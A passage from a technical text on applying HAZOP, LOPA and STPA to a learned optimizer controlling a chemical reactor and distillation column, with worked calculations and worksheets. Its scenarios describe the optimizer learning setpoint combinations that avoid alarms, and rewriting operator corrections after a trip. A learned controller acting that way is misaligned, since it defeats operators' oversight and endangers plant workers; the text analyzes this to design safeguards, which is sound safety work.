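Most of these guidewords describe why a network goes wrong, not what an observer would see. All four counterparts in the table could lead to the same visible deviation, too little cooling water, so a team that used each as a guideword would write nearly the same row four times. It would also be confusing deviations with causes, which Primatech warns against. The words are more useful as prompts in the cause column, after the team has identified a wrong setpoint.

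Chambers's LOPA has a similar mixture of useful ideas and weak points. In one scenario, a change in the vehicle's surroundings makes its training data out of date, and it hits an object. Chambers assumes that this begins 0.1 times a year, the customary figure for an ordinary control loop. Four layers protect against a collision: the AI's own anomaly detection (which fails one time in ten), an operator's remote override (one in ten), a separate laser-based system (one in 100) and an emergency stop button (one in ten). The result is

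0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ collisions a year,

compared with a target of 10⁻⁵. The worksheet also notes, however, that the anomaly detection may fail together with the AI if both learned from similar data. In addition, both the override and the button need an operator to react. If the anomaly detection gets no credit and the two operator actions count as one layer, the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, which is ten times the target instead of a tenth of it. Chambers draws the general lesson that analysts cannot assume independent layers when AI is involved.

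The worksheets are conceptual, and Chambers left out hardware faults and what the slides call crossover faults. This is a serious gap for a plant, where failed transmitters are common and the network has to respond. Chambers also warns that reviews at fixed intervals or after particular events can miss risks that change over time.

### A table for the example plant

The hazard list in *Artificial Intellegence and Functional Safety* (Wiggins and Hume, 2024) comes closer to process control. The paper distinguishes AI that directly controls equipment from AI that only helps prepare safety evidence. The list includes variability, where the same input gives different outputs, and drift, where the output changes over time. With its frozen weights, the learned optimizer has neither hazard, although the plant around it can drift.

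*Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) applies HAZOP to the system that controls a dam's spillway gates. The controller is not a learned one, but the study attaches guidewords to sensor readings, control signals and actuator responses, which a learned controller also has. *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026) instead reviews how AI could improve HAZOP studies.

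A team can combine these lists with the guidewords from the HAZOP standard (IEC 61882) and the questions from CHAZOP. The combined list for the learned optimizer might look like this.

| Part | Deviation | Example | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Missing | The water-temperature transmitter fails | "No"; Qi and colleagues |
| Input | Stale | All 40 measurements are ten minutes old | "Late" in IEC 61882 |
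| Input | Biased | The feed meter reads 10% too low | "Less", applied to sensor readings |
| Input | Mutually inconsistent | The jacket valve is closed, but the flow meter shows full flow | "Invalid", Qi and colleagues |
| Input | Outside the training range | Warm water and a fouled condenser occur together | "Generalisation failure", Chambers |
| Output | None | The optimizer's computer stops | Functional failure analysis, Kurd and Kelly |
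| Output | High or low | The cooling-water setpoint is too low | "More" and "less" |
| Output | Late | A water increase arrives after the feed increase that needs it | "Late" in IEC 61882 |
| Output | Oscillating | The steam setpoint swings up and down | Time-scale separation between control layers |
| Output | Jointly inconsistent | Feed, reactor temperature and cooling water are each slightly wrong | "Invalid", extended from data to setpoints |
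| Model | Wrong version | The plant loads last year's weights | CHAZOP questions about control of code |
| Model | Drifted plant | Engineers replace the column's trays after training | "Drift", Chambers; Wiggins and Hume |
| Objective | Incomplete | The reward has no term for spare cooling | "Part of", Qi and colleagues |
| Objective | Wrong | The energy price triples, but the runaway penalty stays the same | "Wrong", Qi and colleagues |

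"Perturbed" has no row because a false reading affects the network the same way whether it comes from an attacker or a faulty transmitter. The distinction matters more in the cause column, since an attacker who can alter one reading can probably alter several together.

The team can analyze some rows without knowing the weights. Suppose the feed meter reads 10% too low and the feed setpoint is 100%. The feed loop opens its valve until the meter reads 100%, which makes the true feed 100/0.9, or about 111%. For the trip to work, the cooling water must then be at least 0.94 × 111%, or about 104% of its design flow. If the optimizer sets the water to 100%, the trip would no longer cool the reactor immediately. A line in the DCS that enforces water ≥ 0.94 × feed would not help if it used the same meter, because it would require only 94% water. The team would therefore ask for an independent measurement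 of the feed.

A missing input often turns into one of the other input deviations. When the water-temperature transmitter fails at dawn, the DCS may keep supplying the last good value, say 18 °C. By mid-afternoon the water has reached 28 °C. The network's reading is now stale, biased by 10 °C and inconsistent with the rest of the plant, but it looks normal on its own. The team should ask how the optimizer identifies a substitute value and how long it may use one.

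An optimizer that sees only the present temperature and steam flow, and not its own recent moves, can cause oscillation. In the steam example from the review of MPC, each extra tonne per hour eventually heats the column base by 4 °C but takes three minutes to have any effect. If the base is 2 °C too cold, the right correction is 0.5 t/h. The optimizer may add 0.5 t/h at once and again after one, two and three minutes, for a total of 2 t/h, which will eventually heat the base by 8 °C. It later has to cut the steam, and it may cut too much for the same reason. The remedy is to include recent moves among the network's inputs or to limit how fast the setpoint can change.

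### Counting the deviations

The table looks short because each row stands for many cases. HAZOP's seven standard guidewords and the optimizer's 40 inputs give

7 × 40 = 280 single deviations.

A HAZOP team could work through the whole list in about 47 hours, or 12 half-day sessions, at ten minutes per combination. The actual time would be shorter because some combinations, such as a reversed temperature, have no meaning.

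Errors in two inputs at once are a different matter. There are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs of inputs, and each input in a pair can have any of the seven deviations, so the number of cases is

780 × 7 × 7 = 38,220.

These would take nearly 1,600 half-day sessions. If the team kept only "missing", "too high" and "too low", it would still have 780 × 3 × 3 = 7,020 pairs. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) describes this as HAZOP's "combinatorial explosion". It also warns that the results become questionable if the team uses too many guidewords or too few.

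The double jeopardy convention would exclude most pairs of independent transmitter failures, but pairs of deviations still matter for a learned controller. One failed input card can make several readings wrong at once, and the convention does not apply to two ordinary conditions that occur together, such as warm water and a fouled condenser, because neither is a failure.

If each run takes ten seconds, one computer can simulate all 38,220 pairs in about four and a half days. The roughly 3.4 million combinations of three deviations would take 100 computers about four days, so up to this point the number of combinations is harder to handle in meetings than in simulation.

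However, a deviation such as "feed meter reads low" is incomplete unless it specifies how low the reading is and what state the plant is in. If each of the 40 measurements can be low, normal or high, there are 3⁴⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, combinations. Checking them all at a million per second would take about 385,000 years.

That number is too high, because measurements in a real plant move together. For example, a hotter reactor sends a hotter stream to the column. Suppose eight independent conditions, such as water temperature, feed composition and condenser fouling, largely determine the other readings. With ten levels for each, there are 10⁸ plant states, and with the 280 single deviations there are 2.8 × 10¹⁰ cases. Full simulations at ten seconds each would take 1,000 computers almost nine years. But a team that only wants to know whether the setpoints satisfy water ≥ 0.94 × feed can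 run the network alone, which takes less than eight hours at a million evaluations a second.

The method can miss errors that occur only between levels. If the water temperature ranges from 10 to 30 °C, ten evenly spaced levels are 2.2 °C apart, so an error that occurs only in a band 1 °C wide has about a 45% chance of including one of them. If the error also requires an equally narrow band of condenser fouling, the chance falls to about 20%. More levels would help, but using 20 instead of ten would multiply the number of plant states by 2⁸, or 256.

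The other gap is the choice of the eight conditions. If nobody puts condenser fouling on the list, using a million levels for each of the other conditions will not find an error that depends on it. The calculation also assumes a steady plant. During a start-up or after a trip, the readings depend on what happened over the previous hour as well as on present conditions.

### Why outputs are easier to list than triggers

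The six output setpoints have only the 728 wrong combinations counted earlier, and the physics of the process reduces the number the team must examine. More feed, a hotter reactor, more recycled raw material and less cooling water each make a runaway worse, while reflux and steam matter little. The team can therefore go straight to the combination of high feed, high temperature, high recycle and low water. If the safeguards can handle that combination at the limits of the DCS clamps, they can handle the milder versions too. The team must add the exceptions it knows about, such as a reactor that runs slightly too cold for hours and builds up unreacted material, but it can give a reason for each one based on the process.

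No such shortcut exists for the inputs. An engineer knows that more cooling water cools the reactor, but no comparable law describes how a trained network responds to warmer water. The network may raise the water setpoint at 24 °C, raise it further at 26 °C and lower it at 28 °C, and testing only the highest and lowest temperatures would miss that.

The count of 728 assumes that the setpoints stay constant. If the optimizer can choose a new combination every minute, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible sequences in ten minutes. Many make little difference because the plant responds slowly, and rate-of-change limits in the DCS rule out many others. Some dangerous sequences remain, especially those in which the feed rises before the cooling does, so "late" and "oscillating" need their own rows.

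The interfaces are as easy to list as the outputs, because the DCS configuration shows every signal that enters or leaves the optimizer. Each signal can be missing, stale or wrong. The files that make up the controller are also few enough to list. But the team cannot list the conditions under which a healthy optimizer with correct inputs chooses a bad setpoint. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) makes the broader point that it is "intractable" to enumerate all possible harms from AI systems, and includes bottleneck analysis among its methods. In the example plant, the six setpoints are the obvious bottleneck.

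The team can therefore enter "optimizer error under unknown conditions" in the worksheet as the cause of each dangerous combination of setpoints, then go on to the consequences and safeguards. Specific triggers, including those found using Chambers's guidewords, go in the same column as examples, so the row remains valid when a new trigger is found.

The unknown conditions still need a frequency if the row goes into a LOPA. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use HAZOP and fault trees to set requirements for a learned component, then sample its inputs to estimate the probability that it misclassifies a random input. The samples have to follow the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use. They also use evidence about how the network behaves near each tested input,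 which partly covers the gaps between tests. Their case studies include a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle.

Dong and colleagues distinguish this kind of testing from testing that looks for as many failures as possible. A HAZOP team needs both, because searching for failures reveals causes that engineers can fix, while random sampling produces a number for the LOPA. The method was built for classifiers, where a wrong answer is easy to define. For the optimizer, the team could count an output as wrong if it breaks a written condition such as water ≥ 0.94 × feed.

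The accuracy of the estimated failure rate depends on the profile. Suppose the optimizer makes its error when the water is warm and the condenser is fouled, and these conditions occur together for two hours, five times a year. That is 10 hours out of 8,760, or 0.11% of the time. Ten thousand samples from a correct profile would include the error about 11 times and would almost certainly reveal it. If the profile left out condenser fouling, ten thousand samples would contain no such case, and the estimated failure rate would be too low.

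## Plant-wide optimizers and HAZOP node boundaries

A HAZOP team examines one node at a time, so the worksheet has no natural place for a cause that acts on several parts of the plant at once. The learned optimizer is such a cause, because its six setpoints are spread across nearly every node of the example plant.

### Why HAZOP divides a plant into nodes

Under the standard that BSI reprinted, teams divide a system into parts whose design intent they can define adequately. Design intent is easy to define for a pipe, which has one normal flow, one temperature and one purpose, but hard to define for a whole plant. The parts are likely to be smaller when the system is more complex or hazardous.

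Some companies merge several lines and vessels into a "super node" to save time. According to Primatech, the same deviation can then occur at several places with different temperatures or materials, which confuses teams and makes them miss scenarios. Primatech expects different ways of dividing a plant to give equivalent results, but acknowledges that nobody has proved this empirically.

Hazards cross node boundaries, so the team has to carry deviations across them. Suppose the example plant's condenser loses its cooling water. In the cooling-water node, the consequence is "no flow to the condenser". In the column node, this becomes a cause of rising pressure, because the vapor stops condensing. No liquid reaches the tank, so it empties and causes "no flow" in the recycle node. The lost recycle then becomes a cause in the reactor node.

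HAZOP procedure makes it hard to follow a deviation from one node to the next. The New South Wales Department of Planning confines the discussion of each guideword to the marked line, the vessels at its ends and the equipment in between. According to the 2001 edition of the HAZOP standard, teams frequently fail to carry deviations forward. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) shows that the 2016 edition replaced this remark with a requirement to follow causes and consequences across the system, and a warning that teams may not cover every eventuality if the system is highly interlinked.

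### Recycle and shared heat

A deviation is hardest to follow when it leads back to where it started. In the example plant, a hotter reactor sends a hotter stream past the column's base, which then boils off more raw material. That material returns to the reactor through the recycle. By the time the team has traced the deviation back to the reactor, it has probably finished with "more temperature" in that node.

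Recycle can also build up a trace component to a significant amount. Suppose the fresh feed of 20 t/h brings in 10 kg/h of a light gas that doesn't react. The gas boils off in the column and reaches the condenser, where a vent removes 10% of it and the other 90% dissolves in the condensed liquid. In steady operation the vent must remove the same 10 kg/h that the feed brings in, so 100 kg/h must reach the condenser and 90 kg/h must dissolve.

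Of the 60 t/h of liquid that condenses, 40 t/h goes back to the column as reflux and 20 t/h goes to the reactor as recycle. The recycle therefore carries a third of the dissolved gas, or 30 kg/h. Together with the gas in the feed, the reactor receives 40 kg/h, four times as much as the feed alone contains. In general,

gas returned = g · (1 − φ)/φ · R/(R + L),

where g is the gas in the feed, φ is the share that the vent removes, R is the recycle and L is the reflux.

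### Three setpoints in three nodes

Suppose the optimizer now raises the recycle from 20 to 24 t/h, lowers the reflux from 40 to 32 t/h, and cuts the steam enough to reduce the vapor at the top of the column from 60 to 56 t/h. These moves increase the reward because they save money on steam and the extra recycle gives the reactor more raw material to convert. The training simulator did not include the gas.

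Together the moves overload the column, which has to separate 44 t/h instead of 40 with less vapor and less reflux. They also send more gas back to the reactor. The recycle now takes 24/56, or 43%, of the condensed liquid instead of 33%. With less vapor to cool, the condenser runs colder and more gas dissolves, so the vent removes perhaps 8% instead of 10%. The formula gives

10 × 0.92/0.08 × 24/56 ≈ 49 kg/h.

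The reactor therefore receives 59 kg/h of gas instead of 40, in 44 t/h of liquid instead of 40, which makes the gas 35% more concentrated. If the gas accounts for 3 of the reactor's normal 6 bar, the pressure rises to just over 7 bar, and a relief valve set at 7 bar opens. The high-temperature trip does not act, because the temperature has not changed. (This calculation ignores the extra heat that a larger recycle brings to the column's base, which would let the optimizer cut the steam further.)

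A node-by-node study would produce rows like these.

| Node | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycle line | More flow | Setpoint too high | Tank level falls; pump may run dry | Low-level alarm | None |
| Reflux line | Less flow | Setpoint too low | Tank level rises; some product in the recycle | High-level alarm | None |
| Reboiler steam | Less flow | Setpoint too low | Tank level falls; some raw material in the product | Low-level alarm; product analysis | None |
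| Reactor | More pressure | Loss of cooling; blocked condenser vent | Relief valve opens | High-pressure alarm | Check the vent regularly |

Each row is correct. The tank's level changes by the condensate flow minus the reflux and recycle flows. The higher recycle alone lowers the level by 4 t/h, as does the steam cut alone, and the lower reflux alone raises it by 8 t/h. If the alarms are 5 t above and below the normal level, any one of these moves, or any two together, sets off an alarm within 75 minutes. With all three, the change is 56 − 32 − 24 = 0 t/h, and neither alarm sounds.

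The moves cancel at the tank because an optimizer that loses reward for every level alarm learns to choose moves that balance there. An MPC or a good operator would balance the tank too, so the case does not depend on a neural network.

The gas builds up slowly. If the liquid takes two hours to circulate once and 83% of the gas comes back each time, the pressure has risen only about two thirds of the way to its final value after 12 hours. If an operator corrects a single wrong setpoint within 75 minutes, the pressure never rises that far.

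The study therefore misses the combined case even if the team carries every consequence forward. The team reaches the reactor node with three separate causes of extra gas, and an alarm would catch each one early. The double jeopardy convention does not excuse the omission, but no step of the procedure requires the team to combine the rows. The omission also affects the response to the high-pressure alarm, which would probably sound before the relief valve opened. Operators who relied on the worksheet would check the cooling and the vent and find both working.

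### Critics and defenders of the method

In *Beyond HAZOP*, Roche, Dupont and Summers (2018) criticize companies for splitting a large plant among several studies for nontechnical reasons, such as which manager runs which unit. They argue that this loses common-cause scenarios, and that HAZOP handles multiple automated actions poorly because it pairs single causes with consequences. The conference version (2018) lists "concurrent safe states" among the scenarios that teams miss. The term probably refers to automatic systems that each move their own equipment to a safe state, but it also fits the three setpoints, each of which is safe by itself.

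Paul Baybutt, who published widely on HAZOP for Primatech, shared the firm's concern about studies that record only single failures. His *Treatment of multiple failures in process hazard analysis* (2013) describes the types of multiple failure and proposes a way to address them. *How Can We Improve HAZOP, Our Old Work Horse* (Pasman and Rogers, 2016) summarizes a later critique in which Baybutt says teams also neglect afterthoughts, become complacent and lose focus in long studies. Pasman and Rogers largely accept this and look for better tools, including process simulation and a "blended" method that combines HAZOP with an analysis of component failures.

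Crawley's partial defense is that some issues come up at least twice, under different combinations of parameter and guideword, so a team that misses one the first time gets another chance. If a team misses an issue one time in five, it misses it twice only one time in 25. Crawley calls a double miss unlikely but possible. The argument holds for a blocked strainer, which would appear under both "less flow" and "more temperature", but not for the three setpoints, because no row contains their combination.

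### Remedies tried on the three-setpoint case

The simplest remedy is to make the optimizer a separate node, with the conditions on its setpoints as the design intent. The worksheet then has a row for "setpoints jointly inconsistent", but the team still has to pick the dangerous combinations out of 728. Checking only high feed, high temperature, high recycle and low water would miss this case, because it leaves out reflux and steam, which matter little for a runaway. It would help to look for combinations that trigger no alarms. For the tank, these are any moves that keep vapor equal to reflux plus recycle, including the three moves.

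A matrix of setpoints against nodes makes the combination easier to see. These are the relevant cells.

| Move | Reactor | Column | Condenser and tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycle up | More gas returns | More to separate | Level falls 4 t/h |
| Reflux down | More gas returns | Less reflux | Level rises 8 t/h |
| Steam down | More gas returns | Less vapor | Level falls 4 t/h |

The table's columns show that the effects add up in the reactor and the column but cancel in the tank. Six setpoints and, say, eight nodes give 48 cells, which would take two half-day sessions at ten minutes per cell. The cells need numbers, because a matrix with only "up" and "down" would not show whether the level changes cancel. Some automated HAZOP tools have the same limitation because they trace deviations through a graph in which each link has only a plus or a minus sign. Pasman and Rogers report that experts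 judged only about 10–30% of the scenarios from one such tool correct and useful, although other developers claim much better results.

The team will catch this case with the matrix only if someone thinks to include the gas. If the reactor column covers only temperature and flow, the three moves look harmless.

HAZOP guidelines already include a wider review at the end. The New South Wales Department of Planning has teams review each drawing as a whole with additional guidewords, and Primatech recommends "global nodes" for the whole process, partly because the causes of a scenario may lie in different nodes. A review of one drawing would miss the gas if the reactor and the condenser were on separate drawings. The team is also tired by the time it does this review.

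Crawley describes an accident in which a wider review found the cause. Two water tanks on an offshore platform shared a vent, and one of them collapsed. The investigators rejected one explanation after another until they did a HAZOP on all the linked drawings together. Water had collected at a low point and sealed the vent, so the tank collapsed under vacuum. Crawley thinks an ordinary HAZOP would probably have missed this. The case is only weak support for a plant-wide pass before start-up, because the investigators already knew the tank had collapsed and kept looking until they could explain it.

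The HAZOP standard recommends fault tree analysis for combinations of deviations. The analyst would start from "relief valve opens" and work backward to the gas, then to the vent and the recycle's share of the condensed liquid. This suits the case well because the analysis starts from the reactor pressure whichever setpoints are wrong. It works only if the analyst already suspects the gas or looks for everything that contributes to the pressure.

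### Simulating combined causes

A dynamic simulator, which calculates how a plant changes over time, can try combinations of failures that nobody has thought of. The largest published attempt to build this into HAZOP is *Toward HaZOP 4.0 approach for managing the complexities* (2020), from Shiraz University in Iran and the Dresden University of Technology. It applied dynamic simulation to an industrial styrene polymerization process so that the team would not have to assume that only one failure happens at a time. The paper justifies this by noting that nearly all major accidents involve multiple failures or domino effects.

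Mokhtarname, Urbas and colleagues (2024) extended this idea in *An artificial neural network approach to enrich HAZOP analysis of complex processes*. They systematically varied the causes of deviations, including their sizes and combinations, and simulated each case. They scored the results, ranked the scenarios with a sensitivity index and sorted them into three severity classes. They then trained neural networks on these runs to predict the scores and classes, so a HAZOP team can get predictions for nearly any combination without waiting for a new simulation. The test case was a real polymerization plant.

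In the example plant, the method would treat the six setpoints as the causes. Five levels for each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, which one computer could simulate in about 43 hours at ten seconds per run. However, each run has to cover enough plant time. After four hours of plant time, the pressure has completed only about 31% of its rise and stands at 6.3 bar, so stopping the simulation there would put the case in the mildest class.

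More importantly, the simulator must model the gas. If the team reuses the optimizer's training simulator, the three moves will look harmless, for the same reason that the optimizer chose them. The team should therefore use a separately built model, or at least have an engineer who did not build the simulator list what it leaves out. The screening network can also miss severe combinations. If 500 of the 15,625 combinations are severe and the network misclassifies 1% of those, it will miss about five. For a set this small, the team can skip the network and look at the simulated results directly.

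Simulation also takes a lot of time. According to a published review, *Process Hazard Analysis Based on Modeling and Simulation Tools* compares a simulation-based study with a team HAZOP, concludes that simulation is very time-consuming, and recommends it mainly for dynamic behavior in critical situations. *Implementation of Dynamic Simulation to Study the Deviation Consequences* (Murillo, Olivier-Maget and Gabas, 2019) limited its work in this way, following a deviation through a plant that makes 85,600 tonnes of cumene a year and varying the specifications of one relief device. A plant team could likewise use the matrix to choose a few combinations and simulate only those. Once the team understands the gas, an engineer can set a limit in the DCS on the recycle's share of the condensed liquid.

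STPA avoids node boundaries because it starts from the plant's controllers and the actions they can take. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* provides some of the evidence that this helps, from a comparison at a fertilizer plant. An experienced HAZOP team produced 436 actions for a carbon dioxide removal system but missed the need to shut a seal-gas valve when another unit tripped, an omission that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate STPA team, which did not know about the fire, found the problem. Nancy Leveson, who wrote the paper, developed STPA, but the HAZOP team's omission is on record. In the example plant, an STPA team would have a place to write down the three setpoints together, but it would still need somebody who knew about the gas.

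## STPA of a learned optimizer above control loops and safety trips

An STPA team starts with the outcomes a plant must avoid and works back to the commands that could cause them. In the four steps of the handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018), the team defines losses and hazards, draws the control structure, finds unsafe control actions and writes loss scenarios that explain those actions.

### Accidents as inadequate control

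Leveson and Thomas group HAZOP with fault trees because both treat an accident as a chain of events, although HAZOP starts from a deviation rather than a failure. STPA is based on the broader idea that "Accidents are caused by inadequate control" (Thomas, 2020, *Introduction to STPA*). Control can be inadequate because a part is broken, but also when every part works as its designers intended.

The handbook's examples include the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs were supposed to signal the landing so that the software could shut down the descent engines. Unfolding the legs also produced a brief false signal. Engineers expected this, but the software's requirements omitted it, and the software shut down the engines 40 m above the surface.

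For a learned controller, the main practical difference between HAZOP and STPA is the standard for judging a command. HAZOP compares the command with the design intent, and the cut in cooling water to 800 m³/h counted as a deviation under only two of the four possible sources of intent. An STPA team asks whether the command can lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to assume that a specified function is safe, so the cut counts as unsafe even though it increases the optimizer's reward. The result of STPA depends on the list of hazards, and a team can overlook a hazard as easily as a deviation.

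### Losses, hazards and constraints

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in a system find unacceptable, such as a death or a long shutdown. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards. The list should not mention individual components or use the word "unsafe", which would make the definitions circular.

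Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* includes an exercise on a reactor much like the one in Kletz's accident, with a catalyst feed, cooling water and a condenser. The losses are economic loss and deaths from toxic exposure. The hazards are a release of the toxic chemical and an inability to make the product.

For the example plant, the losses could be death or injury (L-1), damage to the plant (L-2) and lost production (L-3). Three hazards cover the cases met so far:

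- H-1: The reactor temperature exceeds the trip limit and keeps rising. [L-1, L-2, L-3]
- H-2: The plant has too little spare cooling to stop a rise in reactor temperature. [L-1, L-2, L-3]
- H-3: The reactor pressure exceeds 7 bar. [L-1, L-2, L-3]

H-2 harms nobody while the plant runs steadily, and if it appeared at all in a HAZOP worksheet, it would be as a weakened safeguard. It is a hazard in STPA because a delivery of unusually reactive raw material could turn it into a runaway.

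The team inverts each hazard to get a constraint. For H-2, the constraint is that the plant must always have enough spare cooling to stop a rise in reactor temperature. While the plant is running, this means water ≥ 0.94 × feed, the condition given earlier.

### The control structure

The control structure is a diagram of what controls what. Controllers with more authority are higher in the diagram, commands point down and feedback points up. The diagram shows which commands exist, without assuming that they are followed. In the example plant, the process is at the bottom and these controllers are above it.

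| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who train the model | Choose the reward and the simulator's scenarios; load new weights into the optimizer | Plant records; reports from operators |
| Operators | Switch the optimizer on or off; enter setpoints by hand; reset the SIS after a trip | Screens and alarms |
| Learned optimizer | Writes six setpoints to the DCS loops each minute | 40 measurements |
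| DCS loops | Move the valves | One measurement per loop |
| SIS | Shuts off feed and recycle; opens the jacket valve fully | Its own temperature sensor |

The DCS loops and the SIS belong side by side, because both act directly on the process and neither commands the other.

Leveson and Thomas write that drawing the structure alone can expose a flaw, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to one component. In the example plant, both the operators and the optimizer write setpoints, and the table doesn't specify whose value the DCS keeps. The SIS also sends no feedback to the optimizer. The team should check whether a trip signal is among the 40 measurements. The scenario below assumes it is not.

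The control structure can extend further up. Thomas's diagram of a chemical plant includes a corporate manager, who sets production goals, and the sales department. These levels could matter for the optimizer too, since an operator who raises the feed by hand may be trying to meet the day's production target.

### Unsafe ways to lower the cooling-water supply

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. A controller may fail to give it when the plant needs it, give it when it causes a hazard, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For the optimizer's command to lower the cooling-water supply, the table might look like this.

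| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The optimizer does not lower the supply when very cold water overcools the condenser, so that more of the light gas dissolves and returns to the reactor | H-3 |
| Given | The optimizer lowers the supply below 0.94 × feed while the reactor is running | H-2 |
| Given | The optimizer lowers the supply while hot material is still reacting after a trip | H-1 |
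| Wrong time or order | The optimizer lowers the supply from 100% to 80% three minutes before the feed falls from 100% to 80% | H-2 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The optimizer keeps the supply at 80% after the feed has returned to 100% | H-2 |

A team that thinks of cooling water only as protection against a runaway would leave the first row empty. H-2 and H-3 can require opposite changes to the same setpoint, which is a reason to give the condenser its own valve.

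Leveson and Thomas divide each entry into five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context and the link to a hazard. In the third row, the context is "while hot material is still reacting after a trip". The context must describe the actual state of the plant, not the controller's incorrect model of it, so the team can fill in the whole table without knowing how the optimizer works.

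The team also cannot drop an entry just because a safeguard exists, since STPA considers the worst case. This rule suits the second row well, because the trip cannot work without the missing water. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete, but the team still has to think of the contexts, and it could not have written the first row without knowing about the light gas.

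Each entry becomes a constraint on the controller. Thomas's slides give templates such as "Controller X shall not provide CMD Y when E". For example, the optimizer shall not lower the water supply until the measured feed has fallen.

These rules may conflict with what the designers want the optimizer to achieve. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) gives STPA a formal mathematical structure, including a method for detecting conflicts between safety requirements and other requirements early in development. In the example plant, the conflict can be found by hand. At full feed, the jacket can hold the reactor at its setpoint with a supply of only 67%, since 1.5 × 0.67 ≈ 1, but the trip requires 94%. An optimizer that minimizes pumping costs would tend to lower the supply toward 67%, while the safety rule forbids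 going below 94%.

### A scenario with conflicting controllers

A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action would occur, or why a safe one would have no effect. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single factors such as "sensor failure", because a list does not show how the factors combine.

Suppose the example plant is running at full feed and full water supply when a delivery of unusually reactive raw material heats the reactor to 5 °C above normal. The trip acts, and no equipment fails.

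| Minute | Controller | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | SIS | Shuts off feed and recycle; opens the jacket valve fully | Reaction gives off 1.41 times normal heat; jacket can remove 1.50 times; reactor starts to cool |
| 1 | Optimizer | Lowers the water supply to 60% | Jacket can remove only 0.90 times normal heat; reactor heats up |
| 3 | Operator | Enters 100% by hand | Full cooling returns |
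| 4 | Optimizer | Writes 60% again | Reactor heats up |
| 6 | Operator | Switches the optimizer off and enters 100% | Full cooling returns |
| 60 | Operator | Switches the optimizer back on and resets the SIS | Feed returns while the water supply is back at 60% |

The optimizer lowers the water because its feed reading has dropped to zero. In the training simulator, the feed reading dropped to zero only in planned shutdowns, when the reactor was already cool and extra water wasted money. The DCS constraint water ≥ 0.94 × feed does not prevent this, because 0.94 × 0 is 0. The constraint looked sufficient in the computer HAZOP, which covered only a running plant.

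The operator's correction lasts one minute because the DCS keeps the most recent value. The delay matters because, by the earlier rough figures, full cooling can bring the temperature back down only while the reactor is less than about 5.8 °C above normal. A further rise of 0.8 °C would use up that margin, and the temperature would then keep climbing until the reaction had consumed enough material.

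Resetting the SIS creates another conflict. The feed setpoint is still 100%, so feed starts to flow as soon as the valves reopen. The DCS raises the water setpoint only after the feed meter registers the flow, and the pump then needs time to catch up.

All the remedies are outside the network. The SIS can send a one-way trip signal to the DCS, which then holds the water supply at 100% until the reactor has cooled. If an operator changes a setpoint, the DCS can ignore the optimizer's value for it until the operator returns control of it to the optimizer. The DCS can also block a reset until the water supply matches the feed setpoint.

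*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* analyzes the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands, in which the protective devices worked as designed. During a restart, operators were warming a reactor when an unforeseen reaction produced gas. High liquid levels triggered a protection system, which closed the gas discharge line to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas. The system had no automatic reset, the operators kept adding heat, and the reactor exploded.

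### A scenario with wrong feedback

A correct reading can also mislead a controller. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft whose wheels have locked. The sensors correctly report zero wheel speed while the aircraft is still sliding.

In the example plant, suppose the cooling-water pump has a bypass valve that returns water to the basin, and maintenance staff leave it partly open. The flow meter sits between the pump and the bypass, so it measures all the water that leaves the pump, including the 15% that flows back. At full feed, the optimizer sets the supply to 94%, the lowest value the DCS allows, and the meter reads 94%. Only 0.85 × 94%, or about 80%, reaches the jacket and the condenser, which is too little for the trip to work.

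A HAZOP team might find the open bypass under "less flow", but STPA also requires the team to ask which controllers depend on the faulty information. Here the optimizer, the DCS line and the operator's screen all depend on the same meter. The jacket valve's position provides an independent check. With a true supply of 80%, the valve has to be about 83% open, well above the 71% limit from the MPC example. An alarm at that limit would reveal the shortage at any feed rate, without a new instrument.

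### An implicit process model

STPA assumes that a controller has a process model of the plant's state and an algorithm that uses the model to choose commands. Many loss scenarios involve a process model that does not match the plant. Leveson notes that, in conventional software, program variables may hold this model. If a program for the example plant had a variable called "reactor idle", an engineer could look up which readings set it, find that zero feed was enough to set it, and correct that line.

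The learned optimizer has no such variable. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens et al., 2026) explains that the control logic of a network trained by reinforcement learning is spread across all of it, which makes it hard to isolate the reasoning behind a particular control action.

Implicit process models are older than neural networks. Leveson and Thomas point out that the constants of a PID controller represent beliefs about how the process behaves. If the process changes, the constants are wrong and the loop may become unstable. An engineer can compare three constants with the result of a step test, but cannot do the same with a network's weights.

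An analyst can still draw some conclusions about the optimizer without running it, because its list of inputs limits what it can distinguish. If it reads only present values, it will respond the same way to a reactor 3 °C above normal whether the temperature is rising or falling, provided that the other 39 readings match. Similarly, the displays at Moerdijk did not show the operators how fast the temperature was rising. Adding earlier readings to the optimizer's inputs would remedy this.

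If the simulator's list of scenarios contains no trips, the analyst knows that nothing in training could have taught the network how a reactor behaves after one. The analyst can then write a suspected error as a hypothesis, such as "the optimizer acts as if zero feed always meant a cool reactor". "Acts as if" is safer than "believes" because it describes behavior that engineers can test.

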